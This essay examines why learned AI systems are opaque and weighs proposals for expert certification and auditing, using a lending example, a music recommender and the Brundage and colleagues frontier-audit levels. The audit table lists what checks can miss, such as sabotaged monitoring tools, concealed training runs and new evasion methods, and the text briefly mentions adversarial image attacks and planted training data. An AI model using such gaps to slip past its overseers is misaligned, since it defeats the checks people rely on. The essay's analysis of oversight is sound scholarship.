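# The opacity of learned AI systems and the case for certification by outside experts

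## How learned systems differ from programmed ones

A programmed system, such as a payroll program or a tax calculator, follows rules that people wrote. For a learned system, people write a training procedure that uses data to set numbers, called parameters, on which the system's behaviour depends. Most of what is now called artificial intelligence (AI) is learned, including chatbots, e-mail filters, and many of the models lenders use to assess borrowers.

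People who rely on a learned system, or who are subject to its output, often cannot find out how or why it produced a given result. This is usually called opacity, and a system that outsiders know only by its inputs and outputs is called a black box. Some researchers have proposed that experts examine such systems on the public's behalf and certify those that meet a standard. Whether that could work depends a good deal on what makes a learned system opaque. A small example from lending illustrates most of the causes.

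### A written rule and a learned threshold

Suppose a bank has a written rule against lending to anyone who earns less than 30,000 a year, and it refuses an applicant who earns 27,000. If she asks why, a clerk can show her the rule. She can see that it applies to her and that only a raise of at least 3,000 would change the decision. She can also object to the rule and ask why the limit is 30,000, since somebody at the bank chose that figure and presumably had a reason.

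A second bank's programmers write a short procedure to find the threshold instead of writing in a figure themselves. The procedure tries each income in the records of past loans as the threshold, counts the mistakes the bank would have made with it, and keeps the threshold with the fewest. A mistake is either a loan to someone who defaulted or a refusal of someone who repaid. The bank's six records are invented for this example. The last column shows the number of mistakes after a change to borrower D's record.

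| Borrower | Income | Outcome | Mistakes with this income as threshold | Mistakes after D's record changes to "defaulted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18,000 | defaulted | 3 | 4 |
| B | 22,000 | defaulted | 2 | 3 |
| C | 28,000 | repaid | **1** | 2 |
| D | 34,000 | repaid | 2 | 3 |
| E | 40,000 | defaulted | 3 | 2 |
| F | 46,000 | repaid | 2 | **1** |

With a threshold of 28,000, the bank would have turned away A and B, who defaulted, and lent to C, D and F, who repaid. Its only mistake would have been the loan to E. Any other threshold would have led to more mistakes, so the procedure selects 28,000, and a new applicant who earns 38,000 gets a loan.

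Suppose D's record now says "defaulted" instead of "repaid", perhaps because D missed the last payments or because a clerk made a typing error. When the bank runs the same procedure again, a threshold of 28,000 produces two mistakes, the loans to D and E, while 46,000 produces only one, the refusal of C. The threshold therefore rises from 28,000 to 46,000, and the bank refuses the applicant on 38,000, although neither the code nor her circumstances have changed.

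An inspector who read only the code could not explain the refusal. He would also need the records and the threshold that came out of them. But this small system is still easy to read, so learning from data does not by itself make a system unreadable. The bank could print "46,000" on a leaflet, and the applicant would know what would get her a loan as well as she would under the written rule. The only reason she would have for the figure is that it fitted six past borrowers best.

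An example with six records also exaggerates how fragile a learned rule is. With a hundred thousand records, altering one would seldom move a single threshold so far, but the effect persists in more flexible models. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) trained small neural networks on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, as a stand-in for creditworthiness, and then retrained them with one person left out. They kept the random starting values fixed so that only the missing record could account for a difference. Removing a 39-year-old man with an eleventh-grade education who worked in the service industry changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the data set. One was for a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree, who had no obvious connection to him. The model had predicted with a confidence of 0.87 that she earned more than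 $50,000, but after his record was removed it placed her below that amount.

Black and Fredrikson turned this into a measure. For a person x and a set of training records S,

LUF(x) = max | P(k; S) − P(k; S without i) |

where P(k; S) is the probability that a model trained on S gives x the answer k, and the maximum runs over every record i and every possible answer k. With the random choices fixed, the value for each person is either 0 or 1: some single removal flips the answer, or none does. Testing every removal would have cost too much, so they sampled 100. About 10% of the people in the census data, and about 7% in a set of German credit records, got a different answer after at least one of those removals. Higher accuracy did not reliably bring the share down. These are worst cases over many removals, in small networks that are now several years old, and they say little about how often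 a real lender's customers suffer in this way. They do establish that the mechanism in the table operates on real data, and on people whose predictions looked confident.

### From one threshold to billions of parameters

A neural network extends the second bank's procedure to a very large number of parameters. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the output to the next layer. The weights are most of the network's parameters. In a loan model, the network's inputs might represent income, age, debts and payment history, and its output might represent the chance of repayment.

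Nobody chooses the individual weights. They start out random, and the training procedure adjusts them. It runs a record through the network and compares the output with what really happened. It then works out whether a slightly higher value for each weight would have increased or reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this with further records, often for millions of rounds. The aim is the same as the second bank's, to find numbers that make few errors on past cases.

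The second bank's one parameter is easy to understand because it is the income below which the bank refuses an applicant. A large network, by contrast, may have billions of parameters, and no manual lists what any of them stands for. A given weight might be −0.0173. It combines with all the others to affect a great many outputs, and a small change to it would alter many of those outputs slightly. Reading a billion parameters at one per second, without a break, would take nearly 32 years and would not explain any of the refusals.

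### Three sources of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). The first is deliberate secrecy, where a company conceals how its system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code even when it is public. The third is a mismatch between how these systems work, by mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions, and how people reason and look for meaning.

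Her spam-filter example illustrates the mismatch. The filter treats an e-mail as a bag of words, ignoring order and grammar. It adds up the weights that training has given to the words present and compares the total with a cut-off. Suppose, with invented figures, that "transfer" has a weight of 0.9, "urgent" 0.6 and "meeting" −0.7, and that the cut-off is 1. A message with "transfer" and "urgent" scores 1.5 and goes to the spam folder. Adding "meeting" anywhere in the message lowers the score to 0.8, so it gets through. A person who reads the well-known letter from a stranger with a fortune to move out of Nigeria recognises a swindle from the story it tells, but nothing in the filter corresponds to a story. Someone could check every addition and still not have the kind of explanation a person would give, and with thousands of words even the checking becomes tedious.

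The bank's written rule can be opaque to an applicant because the bank keeps the figure secret, or because the figure sits in code that the applicant cannot read. The mismatch does not arise. A very long program may also be hard to follow, but somebody wrote each line for a purpose. With the large network, the bank's own engineers may be unable to say why an applicant failed, even if they want to be open.

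Each source of opacity has its own remedy. Disclosure addresses secrecy, as does letting a trusted outsider examine the secret material in confidence. Education or hiring an expert helps with lack of skill. None of these remedies resolves the mismatch, which requires either a simpler model or a way to learn about a complicated one without reading it.

### The argument for delegating the watch to experts

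In their introduction to *AI for Everyone*, Kokuryo, Maracke and Walsh (2020) make an early, brief case for outside checking. The book came out of a research project that the Association of Pacific Rim Universities launched in 2017 with financial support from Google. They write that traditional information systems run on predetermined algorithms, whereas "much of AI's behavior depends on the data that it learns from". Users cannot see how that behaviour comes about, and people fear that "black box" machines will manipulate society. Users might therefore delegate the monitoring to others, such as experts, through certification.

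The two banks support the claim about data. But learning from data doesn't by itself make a system opaque, since the threshold of 46,000 comes entirely from data and anyone can read it. To be opaque, a learned model must also be secret or too large to follow, and the systems that worry people most are usually both.

The book is less consistent about manipulation. One passage lists black-box machines manipulating human society among four threats, while another lists the *fear* of such machines. The difference matters because a certificate might calm the fear without reducing the danger. The project's main behavioural study, by Danit Gal, examined 447 user reviews of the companion chatbot Replika. It found mostly satisfied users and some emotional and social harm. These findings have more to do with attachment than with hidden influence.

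Certification is proposed tentatively, with the suggestion that delegation "may also provide a solution". "Also" refers to earlier work by two other contributors, Brian Lim and Sameer Singh, on ways of explaining a system's output to its users. Roland Yap, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, supplied the framework for certifying.

Ten thousand loan applicants cannot each learn statistics and obtain the bank's records, but one competent body can do the monitoring for all of them, as auditors examine a company's accounts for shareholders who will never see the ledgers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable. It argues that many of the details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so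 publication alone will not produce well-founded trust. It also argues that outsiders should not settle for companies "checking their own homework", an approach with a poor record in other industries.

These grounds address the secrecy and lack of skill on Burrell's list. An outside examiner can sign a confidentiality agreement to see what the public may not, and can bring training that the public lacks. The mismatch remains, because examiners are human too and can learn no more from a weight of −0.0173 at first sight than the applicant can. Delegation helps with the mismatch only to the extent that experts have tests or instruments that work better than reading the weights, and much of the dispute over certification is about how good those tests and instruments are.

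### Audit, certification and self-certification

An audit is an examination of a system or its developer against stated criteria. It ends in a report, which can run to many pages, and its verdict can be mixed. Brundage and colleagues distinguish two activities within an audit. Verification checks whether a claim is true, such as the bank's claim that its model does not use postcodes. Evaluation measures or analyses properties of the system or the organisation, such as how often the model turns down people who would have repaid. The frontier AI audits they propose would include both, with deep access to information that the company does not publish.

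Certification reduces such an examination to a formal statement that the system or its developer meets a standard. ISO/IEC 17000 is the international standard that defines the field's vocabulary. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure initiative, reproduces its definition of the general term, attestation, as the issue of a statement that something fulfils specified requirements. The companion entry, Gaia-X's *Certification*, explains that attestation by a third party is called certification. Products, processes, systems and persons can all be certified, according to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the International Accreditation Forum, an association for the bodies that vet certifiers. An AI certificate could therefore concern a model's behaviour or the way a company manages its models.

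Self-certification is a developer's own published statement that its system meets a standard. In ISO vocabulary, such a statement is a "declaration" and only outsiders issue a "certification", but Yap follows the common, looser usage. He sees some value in the practice. It requires the public to place more trust in the developer, but it may be the main option available for a free, open-source service.

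According to a note in the same standard, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. A refused applicant who learns that the bank's model is certified knows that somebody examined it against a list of requirements, but not what was on the list or whether she has any claim if the certifier was wrong. The certificate may also be out of date. After the second bank re-ran its procedure, a certificate for the threshold of 28,000 would have described a system no longer in use. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, to the software around it or to the way people use it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

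Researchers do not yet use "audit" and "assurance" consistently, so readers have to check what each author means. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for those that also cover the development process, partly because "audit" suggests punishment after the event. Other researchers use "audit" for both.

### Four views

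People who accept that learned systems are opaque still disagree about the remedy. Advocates of certification want qualified outsiders to examine the systems and vouch for them, since users cannot. Others reply that opacity is largely the developers' doing, because developers decide what to build, what to record and what to keep secret. They think the law should hold developers accountable for the design instead of treating opacity as unavoidable. A third group wants to give people something they can understand, either a model as simple as the second bank's threshold or an explanation of the particular decision. The last group distrusts certificates in general. They argue that a certifier paid by developers has a reason to be lenient, and that a lenient certificate may be worse than none because people will rely on it.

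## The view that experts should certify what users cannot inspect

### A music recommender

Even a low-stakes system can be far beyond its users' ability to check. Gryz and Rojszczak (2021), in *Black box algorithms and the rights of individuals*, describe a song recommender they worked on for KKBOX, a large Asian music streaming service. Its data covered 30,000 users, 360,000 songs and about 7 million user-song pairs, along with details such as the user's age and the song's genre.

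The designers calculated further features from these data, including the number of listening sessions per user, the number of songs per session and how long the user had been registered. This brought the total to 185, about ten times the original number, and some of the calculated features mattered a great deal. If a listener asked why she got a particular song, an honest answer would have to include quantities that are not in the original data.

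The system recommended songs using a weighted average of predictions from five complex algorithms. The resulting model included a forest of more than 1,000 decision trees, each at least 16 levels deep. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether the user is over 30 or whether the song is longer than four minutes. Tracing one recommendation through the whole forest by hand might require answering 16,000 questions, and would still cover only part of the system.

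The listener usually wants to know why she got this song and not the one she expected. Some trees favour one song and some the other, and no single tree contains the reason one was chosen. Gryz and Rojszczak conclude that an ordinary user could not understand the model, or even an explanation of it, and that experts would have to verify the explanation and tell the user they had done so.

The example is good evidence that users cannot check such a system, but weaker evidence that experts can. Gryz and Rojszczak concede that even an expert who tried to trace the system's workings would get unreliable results. They want experts to test whether its decisions are statistically correct and fair, which does not require anyone to answer 16,000 questions.

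They also reject the argument that explanations are pointless because nobody would understand them. Most airline passengers do not know how a processor works, but a court can still establish whether a faulty one caused a crash, because it can appoint expert witnesses. Patients who know no medicine can sue for malpractice for the same reason. People subject to an automated decision need someone who can understand the evidence for them, and a right to have that person see it.

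### Disclosure to overseers only

Publishing everything might seem simpler than certification, since any competent outsider could then check the system. De Laat's *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2017) starts from the default that developers should open the training data, the model and its use to everyone, then tests it against four objections.

One objection to making training data public is privacy. The data often consist of records about people, which data brokers can collect and resell once they are published. De Laat would let each person see their own entry, but only an oversight body could demand the whole database.

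Another objection to disclosure is that people will game a system they can read. De Laat contrasts predictive models with the rankings on hotel and restaurant sites, where disclosure does no harm. A hotel owner who learns that guests rate cleanliness will clean the rooms, which is what everyone wants. A lender's model, however, relies on indirect signs. Applicants who learn that it counts credit cards against them can get rid of their cards without becoming any more likely to repay, which makes the sign less useful for predicting repayment. Tax evaders could likewise stop making the large charitable donations that mark them out for inspection. De Laat adds that publishing a model that relies on race or religion could stigmatise whole groups.

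Companies object to disclosing their models on competitive grounds, because they regard the models as property. De Laat finds this argument weak, since open-source firms have prospered without secrets. But few companies agree with him, so he proposes as a compromise that oversight boards inspect the models and be required to keep them secret.

The last objection is that disclosure would achieve little because the models are inherently opaque. A single decision tree is easy to read, but developers get more accurate predictions by combining many. In a technique called bagging, they train several hundred trees on random samples of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Each tree remains readable, but nobody can trace the final prediction to a single one.

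De Laat concludes that, for the present, only oversight bodies should see everything, but that people affected by a decision should still get a full explanation of it. The objections about privacy, gaming and competition support this arrangement, because each concerns a harm that public disclosure would cause and confidential inspection would avoid. Inherent opacity is a different problem, because an oversight board would find a model made of several hundred decision trees as hard to understand as anyone else would. De Laat recognises this and wants developers to prefer models that people can interpret, even if those models are somewhat less accurate. He makes a strong case for letting certifiers see secret material, but he does not show that they would understand it.

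### The economics of a single monitor

A body that inspects on everyone's behalf also saves a great deal of duplicated work. Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, analysed this saving to explain why banks exist. Suppose n people have money in the same business, and each would have to spend K to inspect it. If they all do so, they spend nK between them. If they appoint one monitor, they spend K once, plus D, the cost of keeping the monitor honest. One monitor is therefore cheaper when

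K + D < nK

The formula includes D because delegation creates a problem of its own. The monitor now knows things that the others do not, and they cannot be sure that it has done the work. The inspection must also be worth its price, so K + D must be no greater than S, the loss that the inspection prevents.

Diamond gave a worked example in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (1996). A firm needs $1 million and borrows $100 from each of 10,000 lenders. Inspecting the firm costs $200, twice what each lender has at stake. If every lender inspected it, they would spend $2 million in total.

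Suppose instead that nobody inspects. The firm's project will be worth $1.4 million with a probability of 80% and $1 million with a probability of 20%, but only the owner will see which, and he can pocket whatever he does not report. The lenders can protect themselves only by demanding a fixed sum, which works out at $1,312,500, and shutting the firm down if he fails to pay. If the project is worth only $1 million, he cannot pay, so they shut the firm down, which destroys the $1 million. The probability of this is 20%, so the expected loss is $200,000. A monitor could see that the owner had only $1 million and accept that instead.

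S is therefore $200,000 and K, the cost of inspection, is only $200, so delegation pays as long as D is no more than $199,800. Even a monitor who is very expensive to keep honest would be worth having.

Banks keep D down by lending to many firms at once. A bank with many independent loans has a fairly predictable total income, so if it cannot repay its depositors, it has probably been careless. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022), in its account of the research behind that year's economics prize, describes the theory as one of banks monitoring borrowers on behalf of lenders. The analogy to AI is loose in places. A careless bank loses its own money, whereas a careless certifier may lose only some reputation, and D could be large if developers pay the certifier. Lenders can also act on what a monitor finds, while a refused loan applicant may have no other bank to go to.

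Diamond also assumes that paying K, here $200, buys a definite answer about how much the firm earned. Nobody knows what it would cost to establish definitively whether a large learned model manipulates people, or whether any sum would be enough. The analogy supports having one inspector instead of 10,000 if inspection works, but it is no evidence that inspection works.

### Yap's ten elements

Roland Yap's chapter in the volume edited by Kokuryo and colleagues divides the certifier's examination into ten elements. The table applies them to the second bank from the previous section, which learned its income threshold from six past loans. The illustrations in the last column are not Yap's.

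| Element | What the developer discloses | For the second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The source of the records, their attributes and values, and any cleaning | The six loan records, and any correction to borrower D's |
| Algorithm | The learning technique, in expert terms and perhaps in a plain summary | Try each income and keep the one with the fewest mistakes |
| Model | Its details, and how the developer trained and evaluated it | The threshold of 46,000 and the count of mistakes |
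| Correctness | Test cases with results, and reasons to think them representative | Results for borrowers who were not among the six |
| Output | How to interpret a result, and what follows from it | Whether a low income means refusal or a second look by a clerk |
| Fairness | The developer's objective, and evidence of meeting it | For example, that men and women who would repay are equally likely to get a loan |
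| Safety | The dangers, the relevant regulations, and how the system meets them | Little to report, though a self-driving car would have much |
| Security | Defences against ordinary intrusion and against attacks on the learning | Protection against forged records that would move the threshold |
| Privacy | Whether outsiders could infer personal data from the system | The threshold is exactly borrower F's income |
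| Assurance | Specific promises about the other elements | A promise to announce any change of threshold |

For many of the elements, the developer can choose full, partial or no disclosure, and the certifier points out what is missing. The model's details are an exception, because Yap thinks an examiner would learn little from half a model and so expects developers to disclose either everything or nothing. A developer can start with modest disclosures and improve on them later.

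Yap deliberately set the requirements low because researchers had not yet worked out how to show that a learned system is correct or fair. He would accept test cases instead of formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that software meets its specification. The test cases are bound to be incomplete, and nobody may know the right answer for some of them. Researchers have also proposed many definitions of fairness that rest on incompatible assumptions, so Yap would have the certifier establish only that a system is "not obviously unfair".

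The security element also requires little. Attackers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, and an image classifier will then label it a gibbon with high confidence. According to Yap, no known defence against such attacks is reliable, so at the lowest level a developer need only acknowledge the threat and estimate the damage a successful attack could do. A system could thus be certified with a known and uncorrected weakness. Members of the public who see only the word "certified" would not learn of the weakness, though an expert who reads the full report would.

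Surprisingly, none of the ten elements is about manipulation, even though Kokuryo and colleagues present certification as a response to the fear that black-box machines will manipulate society. Yap also left out ethics, because he was unsure whether anyone could evaluate it. A certificate under this framework could contain a good deal of information about a chatbot's data and security but none about its influence on users.

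Yap allows for two kinds of certifier. The developer can certify its own system by publishing the details, or an outside expert can examine it with deeper access than the public has. He thinks that ideally both would happen, so that users would have both the developer's disclosures and an independent opinion. The developer and the outside certifier would negotiate the scope of the work, and the certificate would state what they agreed. The outside examination might happen once a year. Where data change quickly, the developer could renew its own statement about them every few months. It would also have to announce any major change.

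This approach is modeled on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. A manufacturer makes claims about its product, and a testing laboratory licensed by a national authority evaluates how far buyers can rely on them. The result includes an assurance level, and the highest, level 7, amounts to formal verification. Yap borrows the general approach without licensing the certifiers.

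Advocates can cite the Common Criteria as a precedent for outside laboratories examining confidential products under an international standard. It is less clear whether this makes buyers safer. Yap reports the complaint that the benefits do not clearly justify the cost, summed up in a customer's question: "How has this CC-evaluated product improved my IT system's security?" Gryz and Rojszczak add that formal evaluation is so slow and expensive that it has mainly been used for systems with sensitive data, such as those of state security. They doubt that European companies would accept such delays while their foreign competitors went straight to market.

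### Certifying the code or the process

Gryz and Rojszczak distinguish two kinds of certification already common in the software industry. Code certification confirms that software is authentic and that nobody has tampered with it since it left the developer. Process certification confirms that an organisation develops and maintains its software according to good practice. It usually relies on management standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security.

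Neither would have helped the second bank's applicant much. The change to borrower D's record raised the threshold without changing the code, so a code certificate would have remained accurate while the bank began to refuse people it had previously accepted. Gryz and Rojszczak point out more generally that code certification does not detect bad training data, even when somebody has planted it deliberately.

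A process certificate would be more relevant, because it could require the bank to check its records before each retraining. It could also cover the data brokers and data-cleaning firms that supply a developer. But it would not show whether a clerk had mistyped this particular record. Such management standards are also mainly internal rules and create no legal duties to the people who use the system or are subject to it.

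For this reason, Gryz and Rojszczak want a certificate for learned systems to also include a statistical check on how reliable the decisions are. At the bank, this would mean comparing the model's decisions with what later happened to a large number of borrowers. Such a check might well have shown that a threshold based on six loans was unreliable, whatever had gone wrong in the office.

### A presumption in court

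Certification is expensive, so developers need a reason to seek it. Gryz and Rojszczak suggest keeping certification voluntary but rewarding it with a legal presumption that a certified system's decisions are correct. Anyone could still challenge a decision in court, but would have to prove that the system had malfunctioned. They mention a related 2016 proposal by the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, in which a public agency would certify AI systems and the developers of certified systems would face less liability for damage.

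The proposal would give developers a strong incentive to let experts inspect their systems, and it would spare courts from examining the same system again in every case. If the certifier had tested the system thoroughly, most challenges to it would probably fail anyway.

The burden of proof would fall on the person least able to meet it. The applicant on 38,000 would have to show that a typing error in another customer's file, which she has no right to see, caused her refusal. Gryz and Rojszczak admit that certification would not tell her why she was refused, even if the system were statistically sound. They also say that certification would spare challengers from needing specialised knowledge, but this is hard to reconcile with a rule that makes them prove a malfunction. English courts presumed that computers worked properly when they convicted sub-postmasters on evidence from the Post Office's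 faulty Horizon accounting system. Such a presumption would be easier to defend if a challenge automatically gave the applicant's own expert access to the data, the model and the certifier's report.

### Frontier AI auditing

By January 2026, advocates were applying the argument to frontier AI developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published that month, Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards.

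They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a sound verdict on one product can be misleading. A developer may guard its public chatbot well while its own staff use a riskier version of the same model, or while the model's parameters are stored where a thief could copy them. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms from people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence. Misuse includes large-scale disinformation, so this scope addresses the fear of manipulation more directly than Yap's ten elements do.

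Advocates of outside certification ask for extensive access, which can include the model's internal workings, records of its training, accounts of how the company used its computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. Auditors would also test versions of the model without its safeguards, to see what it could do if the safeguards failed. To protect trade secrets, they might work on the company's premises or in an isolated computing environment. The isolated environment would also prevent the company from watching the tests, so it could not train its model to pass them.

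An audit can establish more when the auditor has to take less on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors have mostly black-box access, which means they can only query the system. White-box access, which lets them inspect its parameters and internal workings, starts at level 3.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
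|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to versions of one system, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months; partial access to internals, extensive documents, staff interviews | Negligence; favourable test results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
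| 3 | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

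These levels improve on a bare certificate because they show the reader what the auditor could have missed. A clean result at level 1 means that a few weeks of testing found nothing alarming and that the auditor largely believed what the company said. Findings would also lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer held, whereas Yap's certificate might remain valid for a year.

The cost of an audit looks small when many people share the benefit. For a system with a million users, a level 1 audit at $600,000 costs 60 cents per user, and none of those users could buy a comparable examination alone. This is Diamond's argument again, although the calculation leaves out the cost of keeping the auditor honest.

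Most of the scheme was still a plan when Brundage and colleagues published it. They considered level 1 achievable and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in early and late 2027, but called both dates uncertain. They cited a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, an evaluation organisation where three of the paper's authors work, as one of the first level 1 audits. They also reported that government institutes in Britain and the United States had found safety problems before models were released, and that the developers had fixed them. These findings are evidence that outside testing is useful, but they fall well short of showing that an auditor can vouch for a whole company.

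Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing also requires meaningful safety standards and strong incentives to comply with them. Without such standards, an auditor can still verify that a company keeps its promises, but the company chooses what to promise.

### Natural opacity

All of these proposals rely on experts, but the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2020) argues in *Through A Glass, Darkly* that experts can resolve only some kinds of opacity. He distinguishes proprietary, complex and natural opacity, which correspond roughly to the secrecy, lack of skill and mismatch on Burrell's list. A court can deal with proprietary opacity by ordering a company to hand over information, and with complex opacity by calling experts. Neither remedy works for natural opacity, where a system relies on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and nobody can explain its results in terms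 that people understand. Chesterman's example is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 using strategies that its own programmers could not explain how it had arrived at.

Certification is a good remedy for proprietary opacity. Chesterman recounts the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after citing a risk score from the program COMPAS. The developer treated its formula as a trade secret. When Loomis objected on appeal that the program took account of his sex, the court remained unsure how it did so. An examiner bound to secrecy could have inspected the formula and told the court how it used his sex.

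Natural opacity is harder for certifiers to address, but advocates have a reply that comes partly from Chesterman. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because clinical trials have shown that the drugs do more good than harm. A certifier could likewise measure how often a model is wrong without being able to explain any single answer. Unlike a drug, though, a model changes when it is retrained, so the certifier would have to repeat the test. Drug trials and model tests also reveal only the effects that somebody thought to measure.

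Experts can also experiment on a model in a way they cannot on a person. An employer who preferred a man to a woman is unlikely to admit to bias and may not be aware of it. Chesterman notes that an auditor can change a hiring model's settings, run it again and see whether the outcome differs. This works only if outsiders have access to the model, which is an argument for the kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose. The auditor must still decide which differences amount to unacceptable bias, and the data used to test a model may share the bias of the data used to train it.

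In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) set out a certification procedure from TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz. They reject the term "black box" and prefer to call learned models "glass boxes", because an examiner can look inside and reproduce every calculation. But they accept that the calculations interact in ways too complex for anyone to comprehend the whole decision, which is more or less what Chesterman means by natural opacity.

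Their better argument is that many failures come from ordinary mistakes by developers, which an expert can find without understanding the model. A common mistake is to report how well a model performs on the data it learned from instead of on new data. The second bank's original threshold of 28,000 misclassified only one of six borrowers, but the bank had chosen it because it suited those six. An examiner would ask for the results on other borrowers.

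Winter and colleagues apply their procedure only to low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known right answers. They chose this area partly because its tasks are well defined, so an examiner can say what counts as an error. A chatbot that gives personal advice is a poor fit because there is often no agreed right answer to compare with its reply. Expert examination is therefore best established for the systems that worry people least, and Winter and colleagues thought that certifying high-risk systems, such as fully autonomous robots working alongside people, was still some time away.

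How much this matters depends on what is wrong with an opaque decision. Chesterman identifies three possible faults. The decision may be inferior, because nobody could scrutinise and improve it. It may be impermissible, for instance because it relies on race. Or it may be illegitimate, because people did not get the reasoned decision they were entitled to. Tests can detect many inferior decisions, and experiments can expose some impermissible ones, even when nobody understands how the model works.

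Certificates do not help when a decision must be justified with reasons. A judge's authority depends on giving reasons that the public can understand, and a certificate that a sentencing program is usually right is not a reason for sending this defendant to prison. Juries are an exception because they give no reasons for their verdicts, but a judge guides the jurors and can often set aside a verdict that no reasonable jury could have reached. Where reasons are essential and a system cannot provide them, Chesterman suggests that some decisions should not be made by machines.

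## The view that opacity is a choice made by developers

Chesterman treats natural opacity as a property of some systems that courts and regulators have to work around. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll thinks people who take this view are looking for understanding in the wrong place. In *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), he argues that people build every system for a purpose and decide at some point that it is good enough to use. Somebody therefore has reasons for using it, and outsiders can ask for those reasons.

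Kroll calls the idea of a purely opaque system a "category error", because it directs attention to the machinery when the responsibility lies with the people who designed it and put it to use. He accepts that the mechanisms of learned models are generally hard to understand, but argues that much of what the public needs to know lies outside those mechanisms.

### Two ways to understand a system

Kroll applies a distinction from logic to software. An intensional definition gives a rule for membership in a collection, such as "the positive even numbers below ten", while an extensional definition lists the members: 2, 4, 6 and 8. Understanding software intensionally means knowing its purpose, how its designers built it and why they chose that design over the alternatives. Understanding it extensionally means measuring its inputs, its outputs and its effects on people.

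The second bank's threshold came from data, but people made several decisions before the procedure ran. They chose to judge applicants by income alone, to rely on six records, and to treat lending to someone who defaulted and refusing someone who repaid as equally bad.

That last choice is easy to overlook. Suppose the bank had counted a default as three times as bad as a mistaken refusal. With the original six records, a threshold of 28,000 would score 3, for the loan to E, while 46,000 would score only 2, for the refusals of C and D. Every other threshold would score at least 4. The procedure would have selected 46,000, and the bank would have refused the applicant on 38,000 without any change to borrower D's record. An outsider could discover this choice and object to it without looking at the learned threshold. The same would be true if the bank used a large neural network, since its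 developers would still have to decide what counts as an error.

ProPublica, an American news organisation, took the extensional approach to COMPAS, the program behind Eric Loomis's risk score. By measuring the program's results, it found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll explains that this disparity follows mathematically from different arrest rates and the design requirement that a given score correspond to the same risk for everyone. Knowing the design therefore shows which requirement people would have to reconsider.

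Developers already hold some of this information. An advertising company may be unable to say why a certain person saw a certain advertisement, but it keeps paying for the system because clicks and profits meet its targets. Outsiders can ask for the targets and results, and whether the targets were the right ones. Kroll imagines a lender whose model learns that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. Dressing well does not make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers could dress up for the interview. Competent reviewers would reject the model no matter how well it fitted past records.

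Kroll is especially critical of scholars who compare the harm from algorithms to pollution, treating it as an unforeseeable side effect. In his view, the comparison "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". Doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, but the law punishes them when their care falls below an accepted standard. He would call it "malpractice" when developers run a learning technique on data without considering what the results ought to capture. He considers the resulting inscrutability a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness".

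### Opacity as a business strategy

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale focuses on companies that benefit from being hard to understand. He defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility" and describes three ways companies maintain it. They can keep outsiders away from information, for example with passwords. They can rely on laws and contracts that oblige insiders to keep quiet. When secrecy fails, they can obfuscate, for instance by answering a request for information with 30 million pages of documents.

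Pasquale's main example is finance. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, described the forces driving modern markets as "unredeemably opaque", even to regulators. If Greenspan was right, regulators might as well leave markets alone. Pasquale asks what would follow if financiers kept their dealings opaque on purpose, to avoid or confound regulation. The industry would then have caused the regulators' ignorance, so that ignorance would be a poor argument for deregulation.

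Disclosure alone does not solve this problem, because financiers have responded to transparency rules by making transactions more complicated. Pasquale wants regulators to limit this added complexity where it brings no substantial gain in efficiency. He suggests that transactions too complex to explain to outsiders perhaps should not be allowed.

Pasquale's account explains the secrecy on Burrell's list well, but it is less helpful on the mismatch. He wrote about banks, credit raters and search engines before today's language models existed, and he thought secrecy mattered more than complexity in the technology companies he studied. His definition also assumes that opacity can be remedied, which is in dispute for large neural networks.

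### Written reasons and liability

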